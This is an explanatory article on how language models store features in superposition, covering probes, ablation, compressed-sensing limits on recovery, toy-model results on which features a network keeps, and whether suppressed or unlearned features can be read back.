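# Distributed features in language models and whether suppressed features can be recovered

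## What it means for a feature to be spread out, suppressed or lost

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns the text into long lists of numbers that represent properties of the text, such as being in French or ending with the word "an". A property represented this way is called a feature. Interpretability researchers try to find where features are represented in these numbers and how the network uses them.

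After training, a model may no longer report a feature, or an experimenter may remove the neurons that seemed to carry it. The feature may then be gone, or it may still be present and readable with the right method. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, study a small case of this problem. They train a network to stop reporting an attribute B while it continues to report the others, and B's output becomes small. They ask whether B has left the network or whether a small change would let the network detect it again. The same uncertainty applies to unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model.

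### Neurons, the residual stream and feature directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP block, which works on one position at a time. Both read the residual stream and add their results to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel between components in different layers, so a late layer can use an early layer's results only if they are in the stream.

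A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) describes its computation in two steps. The neuron first multiplies the normalized stream x by its input weights w, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function σ, which gives its activation a = σ(w · x). It then adds a times a fixed output vector to the stream, so its contribution always points along the same line and only the amount varies. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, more than 14,000 neurons per layer do this at once, and all their contributions are summed in one vector.

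What counts as a feature is harder to pin down. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered counting any function of the input as a feature, or only those properties that a human can understand. They preferred a third definition, a property to which a large enough network would reliably give a neuron of its own, and said they were not very attached to it. Their assumption about form matters more here. Each feature has a direction, a fixed vector that the feature adds to the activations when it is present, scaled by how strongly it is present. When several features are present their vectors add up:

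h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the vector of activations, each f is the value of a feature and each w is that feature's direction. This is a hypothesis about trained networks, and it fits much of what researchers find in them, though probably not everything.

### Reading a feature and removing it

A decoder is any rule that estimates a feature's value from the activations. A linear decoder takes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear one can also apply thresholds or more complicated rules. A probe is a decoder trained on a model's activations, using examples where the feature's value is known. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random input with the feature above a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

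A good probe score shows only that the information can be read from the network. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, imagines a network with a separate neuron for every pairing of a shape and a color. A linear probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the red-circle neuron, the red-square neuron and so on, but Olah sees no reason to say that this network has a "red" feature. A good score also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads.

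Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by ablation, which means removing something and measuring what changes. They can set an activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. The result also depends on what they remove. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a transformer with logic-like units in its MLP blocks, one of which separates function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating that unit's output had a negligible effect on the predictions, less than a thousandth of a nat. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size, so testing only the unit would have made the feature look useless. Later components can also make up for part of a loss within the same pass (self-repair), which is another reason to be wary of a small effect.

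### Four ways of storing a feature

The idea that a network might spread its contents over many units is older than language models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted a local representation, which has one unit for each thing, with a distributed one, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Their small network linked 20 letter strings to 20 meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. Removing one middle unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words without erasing any single word.

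A layer with two neurons is enough to show the main possibilities for features. Suppose a text can be French, a question, a legal text, or any combination of these, and each feature has the value 1 when it is present and 0 when it is not. Each pair in the table shows how much a feature adds to neuron 1 and neuron 2.

| Code | French adds | Other features add | If neuron 1 goes |
|---|---|---|---|
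| One neuron per feature | (1, 0) | question (0, 1) | French vanishes, question is untouched |
| One feature over both neurons | (0.7, 0.7) | question (−0.7, 0.7) | French alone and question alone both leave 0.7 |
| Partial copies | (0.7, 0.7) | nothing | French still leaves 0.7 |
| Overlapping directions | (1, 0) | question (−0.5, 0.87), legal (−0.5, −0.87) | French vanishes, question and legal stay distinct |

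The code that spreads French over both neurons is the one-neuron-per-feature code rotated by 45 degrees. Neuron 2 now goes up as much for questions as for French, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. But the directions for French and questions are still at right angles (−0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0), so they do not overlap. Multiplying each neuron's value by 0.7 and adding the results gives 1 for French (up to rounding) and 0 for a question. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rotation to make the point that whether neurons look mixed depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the code back restores the original numbers, so no information is lost.

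We should expect features in the residual stream to be spread across many axes, because those axes have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could apply an invertible linear map to the residual stream, undo it in the weights that read from the stream, and have the same model. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some reason to line up with neurons, though they don't have to. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. Its neurons respond to combinations such as x + y and x − y, so they look mixed to anyone who expects to find x and y, even though the network has only two quantities to store.

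French adds the same two numbers in the spread code and in the code with copies, but the codes differ in what else uses those neurons. With copies, either neuron alone is enough to detect French, though the signal is weaker and more easily spoiled by noise. The layer then has no room for question. This difference is easy to see with two neurons, but in a layer of thousands, removing one neuron may have almost no effect under either code. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) ran into this ambiguity when it found that no single unit was responsible for the computation, which fitted both many copies of one computation and one code spread across the block.

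Trained models do contain something close to partial copies. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no harm. Removing all six moved the probability of the model's top-ranked next word by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. When the researchers kept those six and four neurons that are active on nearly everything, and deleted the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the probability moved by only 0.08. They describe the arrangement as mostly "redundant voting".

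Overlap is different from spreading. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so if a layer stores three features in them, some directions must overlap. Reading along the French direction then gives 1 for a French text, but 0.5 for a French text that is also a question, because the question feature changes the reading. This error is called interference. Researchers call the overlap superposition when a decoder can still read the features well enough, which lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions. Features can overlap even when each one involves only a single neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels.

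### What may have happened to a feature that no longer shows

In the mildest case, the feature's output has only become small. Samanta and colleagues studied a network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. In a version with a smooth output function, training against feature B cut the typical size of B's output to about a twentieth, from 0.136 to 0.007. The output still separated inputs with B from inputs without it nearly as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.851 compared with 0.853 before the training.

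A feature can also be present in the activations without affecting the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time. A linear probe on its internal activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, on forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data. Most of this information also reached the model's final scores for YES and NO, since the gap between the two scores ranked the problems with an AUROC of 0.887. But the YES score was always higher, so the model never answered NO. Villuri and colleagues distinguish this kind of misplaced threshold from a readout along the wrong direction, where the final scores would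 be useless and only a probe would detect the feature.

*Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual questions, defines hidden knowledge more strictly. Knowledge counts as hidden only if some function of the model's internals ranks answers more accurately than any function of its observable outputs. If the YES and NO scores count as observable, only the improvement from 0.887 to 0.96 in the Qwen case reflects hidden knowledge, and the rest of the gap comes from a badly set threshold.

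Attenuation goes further by shrinking the feature's contribution to the activations. When Samanta and colleagues also let the network retrain the weights that write B into the four numbers, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. A linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511, close to guessing, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees still scored 0.722, so B had not been deleted. It was faint enough that adding random noise a tenth as large as the original activations lowered the tree probe's score to 0.502.

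The last possibility is that no decoder can read the feature. This happens when inputs that differ in the feature produce identical activations. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, show this with colors, using the same three overlapping directions as the table: red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue has the same activations, (1/3, 0), as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can tell them apart. For the salmon, the first coordinate is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the green and blue parts cancel in the second.

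A failed probe alone cannot establish that a feature has been lost, as the tree probe's success shows. The model may also never have computed the feature. Villuri and colleagues had models follow an ant through a series of moves on a grid and judge a claim about where it ended up. On paths too long for the model to track, the probe scored 0.58 and the model's own scores reached 0.54, most likely because the model had not worked out the answer.

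### Recoverable by which decoder, on which inputs, and how accurately

Calling a feature recoverable means little until these three things are fixed. Shi and colleagues measure recovery of a feature f by

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the decoder) / (variance of f),

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A feature is then recoverable if some decoder of a stated kind reaches at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error one will put up with, on inputs from a stated distribution.

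Changing any of these can change whether a feature counts as lost. For example, a linear probe cannot read the attenuated B, but a tree probe can partly read it. Similarly, the code gives different colors the same pair of numbers only if all three primaries can occur together. If at most two are present at once, each pair belongs to exactly one color and no information is lost.

How much error is allowed matters just as much. In another experiment, Samanta and colleagues suppressed B in a network whose output function sets negative values to zero, then restored a single number, the constant added to B's output before that step. B's average AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815, which shows that information about B had survived. But when the threshold was set to allow about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

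## What can be read back from a layer with more features than dimensions

How well a decoder can read features whose directions overlap depends on how large the interference is and on what the decoder can do about it. To calculate the interference, it helps to write the additive model in matrix form. Take a layer with m dimensions that stores d features, put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W, and list the feature values as f. The activations are then

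h = Wf

plus a leftover ξ for noise and anything else the model doesn't describe. A linear decoder for feature i multiplies the activations by a readout vector v. Shi and colleagues split the result into three parts:

v · h = (v · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (v · wⱼ) fⱼ + v · ξ

Here (v · wᵢ) fᵢ is the signal, the sum over the other features j is the interference, and v · ξ is the residual.

The readout vector does not have to point along the feature's own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap in two dimensions. If the readout vector for cat is at right angles to the happy direction, and the one for happy is at right angles to the cat direction, both readings are exact. This no longer works with three features in two dimensions. In the earlier example with French, question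 and legal texts, reading French along (1, 0.58) instead of (1, 0) removes the interference from question but doubles the interference from legal, so the French reading for a French legal text is now 0.

### The least possible overlap

However cleverly a network arranges d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least

d(d − m)/m.

The bound follows from the d-by-d table of dot products between directions. At most m of the table's eigenvalues are nonzero, and they add up to d because the diagonal contains d ones. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which has a minimum of d²/m when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves d(d − m)/m. For three features in two dimensions, the bound is 1.5. The French, question and legal directions meet it exactly, since each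 of the six ordered pairs contributes 0.5² = 0.25.

In a large layer, the overlaps between feature directions can be very small. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions holds ten times as many features, 40,960, with their directions spread as evenly as possible. The typical overlap between two directions is only about 0.015. If 20 random features are present, their overlaps have mixed signs, so they partly cancel and together shift a reading by about 0.07. A present feature reads as roughly 1 and an absent one as roughly 0, so a threshold of 0.5 almost always separates the two.

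### Two features in one number

The decoder's role is easiest to see when two features share one dimension. Shi and colleagues work through the code h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is present independently with probability p. The table also shows a variant that stores the second feature at half strength.

| f₁ | f₂ | h = f₁ − f₂ | h = f₁ − f₂/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
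| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For h = f₁ − f₂, a simple nonlinear decoder uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. It reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). This is correct on every pattern except the last, where both features are present and the decoder reports neither. That happens with probability p², and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

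R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder for f₁ is p + h/2. At p = 0.1, it gives 0.6 when only f₁ is present, 0.1 when neither feature is, and −0.4 when only f₂ is. Its R² is 0.5 for every p, because the two features contribute equally to the variation in h and no weighted sum can separate them.

A better decoder would barely reduce the error that the ReLU leaves, because nearly all of it comes from the code itself. h is 0 when both features are present and also when neither is, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart. At p = 0.1, the best possible decoder reaches an R² of 0.890, compared with 0.889 for the ReLU.

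Storing f₂ at half strength removes this collision without widening the layer. The four patterns now give four different values, 0, 1, −0.5 and 0.5, so without noise, a decoder that looks up the nearest value in a table is always right. However, this code tolerates less noise than the original. Neighboring values are 0.5 apart, so noise larger than 0.25 can push h closer to the wrong one. In the original code they were 1 apart, and noise had to exceed 0.5 to cause a new mistake. Adding a third feature at quarter strength would give eight values 0.25 apart and halve the tolerance again.

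With unlimited precision, then, a single number could hold any number of yes-or-no features. Shi and colleagues give the limit for finite precision. If each activation lies between −R and R, and a decoder can only distinguish values at least δ apart, then it can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m patterns across m activations. With R = 1 and δ = 0.5, one activation has five distinguishable values, which is enough for the four patterns of two features but not for the eight patterns of three. The loss therefore depends on the precision and noise of the activations as well as the width of the layer.

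A network might not be able to use such a code. As h rises from −0.5 to 1 in the half-strength code, f₂ is present, absent, present and absent again. The output of a single ReLU neuron that reads h can only rise or only fall as h increases, so it takes several neurons to recover f₂. Elhage and colleagues discuss a related scheme in which the encoding is also nonlinear, and they doubt that models use it widely. They argue that the network would have to unpack the values before it could compute with them normally, that such a finely tuned scheme might be hard to learn, and that the packing and unpacking would use up neurons. They present this partly as intuition and leave the question to experiments.

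### Compressed sensing and the width each decoder needs

A lookup table is impractical for a large layer, because there are more than 10¹⁰¹ ways for 20 out of a million features to be present. Compressed sensing avoids the table by relying on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present at a time. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) showed that linear programming, a standard optimization method, can rebuild a sparse list of numbers very accurately from a small number of random measurements. Here, the measurements are the activations. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce h, the decoder returns the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

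The French, question and legal directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three feature values leaves h unchanged. If only French is present, the candidates are (1 + t, t, t), and the sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, which is the right answer. If French and question are both present, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t). When the decoder allows negative values, the smallest sum is at t = −1, and it wrongly returns a negative amount of legal text. Restricting the decoder to nonnegative values moves the smallest sum back to t = 0, which is correct.

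The failure with negative values is an instance of a general limit. *Bit Precision Analysis for Compressed Sensing* (2009) notes that it takes at least 2k measurements to distinguish all lists with k nonzero values, so two dimensions are enough for only one nonzero value. In exact arithmetic, 2k measurements are also sufficient. But an exact real number has infinitely many digits, so we have to count the precision of each measurement as well as the number of measurements.

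Recovery takes more measurements if it must also give a good approximation when the input is only roughly sparse. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proves that this requires on the order of k log(d/k) measurements, which earlier methods had already achieved. According to *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), this limit comes from the amount of information in the measurements, so it applies even to decoders with unlimited computing power.

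A single linear map needs far more dimensions if it must work for every combination of k features. Garg and colleagues required it to read each feature to within a fixed error ε, for features with values between −1 and 1. They proved that the width must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k), and that k² log d is enough. Random directions in m dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√m. If k present features all shift a reading the same way, the error is about k/√m, and keeping it below ε requires about k²/ε² dimensions. Choosing the directions more carefully does not help much, because in a layer that is too narrow, some readout vector must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so on some input they add up to more than ε.

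| Decoder | How it reads features | Width needed for k present features out of d |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | A fixed weighted sum for each feature | Nearly k², to work on every combination |
| Linear map plus ReLU | The same sums with an offset, then negatives set to zero | Nearly k² on every combination, about k log d on most random ones |
| Sparse optimization | The candidate list with the smallest sum of absolute values | About k log(d/k) |
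| Any decoder | No restriction | About k log(d/k) if it must tolerate imperfect inputs |

For a million features with 20 present, k log(d/k) is about 220, while the two bounds for a linear map are about 1,400 and 5,500. These figures omit constant factors, which can be large. With constants included, the random construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 88,000 dimensions to guarantee errors below 0.5 in this case.

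Adding an offset and a ReLU to the linear map does not remove the k² requirement, as Garg and colleagues prove for yes-or-no features. Neither an offset nor a ReLU can reverse the order of two scores, so if the weighted sum cannot separate the inputs with a feature from those without it, adding them doesn't help. The ReLU did raise R² from 0.5 to 0.89 in the two-feature example, but only by correcting the numerical values, since the weighted sum already ranked the inputs well. Neither decoder could handle the case with both features present.

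The k² requirement comes from worst-case combinations of features, and typical inputs need far fewer dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. With four features present, an absent feature can read as high as 4/7, and a present one can read as low as 1 − 3/7, which is also 4/7. No threshold separates the two, so recovery is guaranteed only for up to three features. Yet when six features are present in their illustration, a threshold at 6/7 identifies exactly the right ones. More generally, they show that a well-arranged layer can recover up to about m/log d random features with high probability, but only about √m if it must handle every combination. A linear map with a threshold can therefore perform nearly as well as sparse optimization on ordinary inputs, as long as the features are binary and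 independent.

These results also explain the common claim that a layer can store exponentially many features. If k stays fixed, the required width grows only with the logarithm of d. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature instead has a fixed chance of being present, k grows along with d, and the number of recoverable features is only proportional to the width. For features that are each present one time in a thousand, the bound is roughly 145 features per dimension, again ignoring constants.

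Faint features also take more measurements to recover. *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery* (2008) shows that when the measurements are noisy, the number required grows with 1/β², where β is the smallest nonzero value the decoder has to detect. Halving β quadruples that number, even for the best possible decoder. This helps explain why a little noise was enough to hide feature B after Samanta and colleagues' training had shrunk its direction.

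### Why a failed linear probe does not show absence

The ceiling of 0.5 in the two-feature example follows from a general rule. Shi and colleagues show that for d uncorrelated features of equal variance in m dimensions, the best linear decoder leaves a total squared error of at least d − m times that variance. The average R² therefore cannot exceed m/d. In the layer with 4,096 dimensions and 40,960 features, this ceiling is 0.1, and reading each feature along its own direction gives an R² of −8. Yet applying a threshold to those readings almost always correctly identifies whether a feature is present. The R² is negative because the features are so rare that their variance is tiny, and small errors on the many inputs without a feature add up to more than that.

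A low score can result from the choice of measure. At p = 0.1, the linear decoder for f₁ in the code h = f₁ − f₂ has an R² of 0.5 but an AUROC of 0.955, because AUROC depends only on how the decoder ranks the inputs.

A linear probe can perform at chance even when the information is fully available. Suppose the probe must detect whether exactly one of the two features in the same code is present, which is true when h is 1 or −1 and false when h is 0. It ranks half of the positive cases above the negative ones and half below, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The absolute value of h separates the cases perfectly. Chance-level performance therefore rules out only a usable weighted sum on the inputs tested.

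A stronger decoder, however, may do computation that the network never does. The absolute value arguably computes "exactly one of two features" from h, and the network may have no such feature. Shi and colleagues describe a related result, that even suitable random one-layer networks make every pairwise combination of their input features readable by a linear map. Elhage and colleagues note that compressed sensing is also much more powerful than the single linear map and nonlinearity in a network layer. The next layer may therefore be unable to recover the information that compressed sensing can.

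### How well language models fit the theory

Most of these results assume that features are sparse, that they add up along fixed directions, and that the decoder knows those directions. Many also assume that features occur independently. Language models satisfy these conditions to different degrees.

A large share of features are plausibly sparse. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models store information about people who are only slightly famous, each of whom probably comes up in fewer than one in a million tokens. But the guarantees depend on how many features are present at once, and we can't count those in a trained model without already knowing its features.

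There is some direct evidence that features combine by addition. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the activations for a picture showing both, as it did for photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline, while adding the raw pixels gave no such improvement. This was a small test on a vision model, and not every feature in a language model fits a single direction. Shi and colleagues discuss work that found days of the week and months arranged in circles within two-dimensional spaces. Changing the position on the circle changed the model's answers.

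The least realistic assumption is that features occur independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together received similar directions, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas", and the months formed a circle much like the one in language models. This happened mostly when the compression was strong or when training penalized large weights, as it does for many language models.

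Correlation can make recovery much easier. Prieto and colleagues show that if the d features vary together in at most m independent ways, a linear decoder can recover all of them exactly, however large d is, so the ceiling of m/d no longer applies. But a decoder that relies on correlations can go wrong when they change. For example, it will tend to overestimate the Christmas feature in a text that mentions December without Christmas, although a ReLU with a negative offset can filter out part of the error. A recovery score measured on ordinary text may therefore not hold on inputs chosen to separate two features that usually occur together.

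The assumption that the decoder knows the feature directions, W, is the hardest to meet. In a toy network we can read W from the weights, but in a language model researchers have to estimate it from activations. They can do this with sparse autoencoders, for instance, which learn a large set of directions and reconstruct each activation from a few of them. Shi and colleagues stress that recovering feature values with a known W and finding an unknown W are separate problems, and a good reconstruction does not prove that the estimated directions are the ones the model uses.

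The premise that language models store more features than dimensions rests mainly on indirect evidence. Elhage and colleagues pointed to polysemantic neurons, which superposition predicts, but these also appear when features are simply rotated relative to the neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, three neurons each respond to various unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations detects one compound word almost perfectly. Superposition predicts this result too, but as Shi and colleagues note, the study did not try to show that a layer has more features than neurons.

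## Which features a network keeps when space is short

When a layer is too narrow to give every feature its own dimension, the less important features usually share dimensions, and the layer often doesn't store the least important ones at all. A decoder can still read a feature that shares a dimension, with some interference, but not one that the layer never stored.

### A small network with too many features

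Much of the evidence comes from the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained them to compress a list of feature values f into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Each feature is 0 with a probability called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wf and f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where f̂ is the reconstruction and b is a list of learned offsets. The readout is tied, which means that the network reads each feature along the same direction that it uses to store it. It therefore can't choose a separate readout vector to reduce interference.

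Training minimizes the average of

Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. An error on a feature with importance 0.5 counts half as much as the same error on a feature with importance 1. Nobody sets such weights in a language model, where the closest equivalent is how much a feature helps to predict the next token.

Elhage and colleagues show the effect of sparsity with five features of different importance and only two dimensions. When the features are dense, meaning they are rarely zero, the network gives the two most important features directions at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores the top four as two pairs of opposite directions and drops only the fifth. At 90%, it stores all five, with directions that form a pentagon.

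A larger network with 20 features and five dimensions behaved similarly. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began sharing dimensions first, and the sharing gradually spread to the most important. A version without the ReLU kept only the five most important features at every level of sparsity, because without a nonlinear step to filter out interference, storing a sixth feature always adds more error than it removes.

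The toy features are independent, so once the network has dropped one, the activations contain no information about it. In a language model, a probe could still score above chance on a dropped feature by predicting it from correlated features that the layer stores, such as predicting "Christmas" from "December".

Correlation can also cause two features to merge. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features, a and b, that were always present together but varied independently in strength. When there was room for only one direction per pair, the networks stored the combination (a + b)/√2 and discarded (a − b)/√2. A decoder can then detect that the pair is present but can't determine how much of it is a and how much is b.

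### When sharing a dimension pays

The earlier example of two yes-or-no features in one dimension can be used to compare dropping a feature with storing both. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p, and the first has importance 1 and the second importance r. If the network stores only the first and always outputs 0 for the second, it makes an error of size 1 whenever the second is present, so its average loss is rp. If it stores both in opposite directions, as h = f₁ − f₂, the ReLU decoder misses both whenever they occur together, so the average loss is (1 + r)p².

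| Code | Average cost | r = 0.05, p = 0.1 | r = 0.5, p = 0.1 | r = 20, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first feature | rp | 0.005 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Only the second feature | p | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both, in opposite directions | (1 + r)p² | 0.0105 | 0.015 | 0.21 |

Sharing beats storing only the first feature when (1 + r)p² < rp, or

r > p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.11, so the second feature is worth storing even if it is only an eighth as important as the first. At p = 0.01 the threshold falls to about 0.01. By the same reasoning, once r exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at p = 0.1, the network does better by dropping the first feature and giving the second the whole dimension.

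This also explains why the changes are sharp. As r rises past 0.11, the loss from sharing falls below the loss from dropping, and the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues tested a similar case with features that vary in strength. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which features were present from 100% to 1%, training ten networks at each setting. The trained networks switched abruptly between the three outcomes, in broad agreement with the calculated losses.

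The threshold of 0.11 comes from comparing only two codes, each with a fixed decoder. Shi and colleagues point out that a decoder does better if it reports the average value of a dropped feature instead of 0. The loss from dropping the second feature is then rp(1 − p), which raises the threshold to p/(1 − 2p), or 0.125 at p = 0.1. They also describe a calculation by Tom McGrath, for a network without offsets, that found another possible code. When both features are common and important, their weights can both end up near 0.71. Each reading is then about half the sum of the two features, so the readings do not show which one is present.

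How often the second feature occurs does not affect the threshold in this example, because making it rarer reduces the benefit of representing it and the interference it causes by the same proportion. If the features have frequencies p₁ and p₂, dropping the second gives an expected loss of rp₂, and sharing gives (1 + r)p₁p₂. The p₂ cancels when we compare the two, so the threshold depends only on how common the first feature is.

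When Elhage and colleagues took five features arranged in a pentagon and made one rarer, the others moved closer to it. Eventually the network dropped the rare feature and arranged the remaining four in opposite pairs. A likely reason is that neighboring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, so the neighbors can make the rare feature look present when it isn't. These false readings do not become less common as the feature becomes rarer.

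### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the available space as a budget to divide among features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as they overlap more. A dropped feature has capacity 0. In the example with French, question and legal texts, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Two equally long, opposite directions in one dimension have a capacity of 1/2 each.

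The capacities add up to at most the rank of W, which is the number of independent directions it contains and is at most m. When row i of the table of dot products WᵀW is scaled to length 1, the square of its i-th entry is Cᵢ. The scaled rows all lie in a space with as many dimensions as the rank of W. Because each has length 1, Cᵢ is at most the squared length of the i-th axis's projection onto that space. Summed over all axes, these squared lengths equal the number of dimensions in the space.

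A feature with low capacity can still be readable. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is the squared correlation between the feature and the projection of the code onto that feature's direction, so it describes only one linear decoder. In the code h = f₁ − f₂/2, the second feature has a capacity of 0.2, but a lookup table can recover it perfectly when there is no noise.

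Scherlis and colleagues then ask how training should divide the available capacity among features. At the best allocation, giving slightly more capacity to any feature that shares dimensions would reduce the loss by the same amount. If the reduction were larger for one feature than for another, moving capacity to it from the other would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than this shared amount, and a full dimension if even the last small amount reduces it by more.

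Whether any features share depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The answer depends on the kurtosis k, which is the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its variance, for features that average zero. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for features that are usually zero but occasionally large. If k is at most 3, each feature gets either a full dimension or nothing. If k is above 3, a feature of importance v gets

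- a dimension of its own if v is above a cutoff λ,
- nothing if v is below 2λ/(k − 1),
- a share of a dimension if v is in between.

The cutoff λ is the value that makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. For features that are present with probability p and uniformly distributed around zero when present, k = 1.8/p. At p = 0.1, features with importance between 0.12λ and λ share dimensions. At p = 0.01, the lower limit falls to 0.011λ, and the network leaves out far fewer features. If features are present at least 60% of the time, none of them share dimensions.

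How a feature's capacity depends on its importance varies between toy networks. In the network that Scherlis and colleagues solved, a sparse feature's capacity rises smoothly with its importance. In the tied autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, capacity tends to stay near 1/2, because features form pairs that point in opposite directions. When Scherlis and colleagues trained that autoencoder with six features and three dimensions, one feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

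### Sharing neurons when there is room

Features can also share a neuron when a layer has enough neurons for all of them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and traces it to the random weights that a network starts with. By chance, one neuron may already respond more strongly than any other to two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both connections. Noise in the activations can encourage this sharing, as can a regularization term in the training loss that favors having few active neurons.

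Two features start out with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons, so with 256 features and 4,096 neurons we should expect about eight such pairs. If both features push the neuron in the same direction, interference tends to drive one of them off that neuron. If they push it in opposite directions, as with h = f₁ − f₂, a ReLU readout can separate them whenever only one is present, so there is little pressure to move them apart.

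A neuron that responds to two features is therefore weak evidence that the layer has run out of space. In language models, the two features may even be related. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that much of the apparent sharing came from different senses of a single word.

### When an easy cue overshadows a harder one

The toy networks drop features because they have too few dimensions. Larger networks can also drop a feature because another one already predicts the right answer. If an easy cue is right on 95% of the training examples, a harder cue that is always right can correct only the remaining 5%, so learning it does little to reduce the training loss.

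*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used linear probes to look for overshadowed features in image classifiers, using pictures of colored, textured shapes. Even before training, the probes could decode color, texture and shape from the upper layers well above chance. Training a network to classify one property made that property easier to decode, unless probe accuracy was already perfect, and generally made the other two harder to decode, though they stayed above chance. When color and shape both predicted the label perfectly, probes decoded color almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training.

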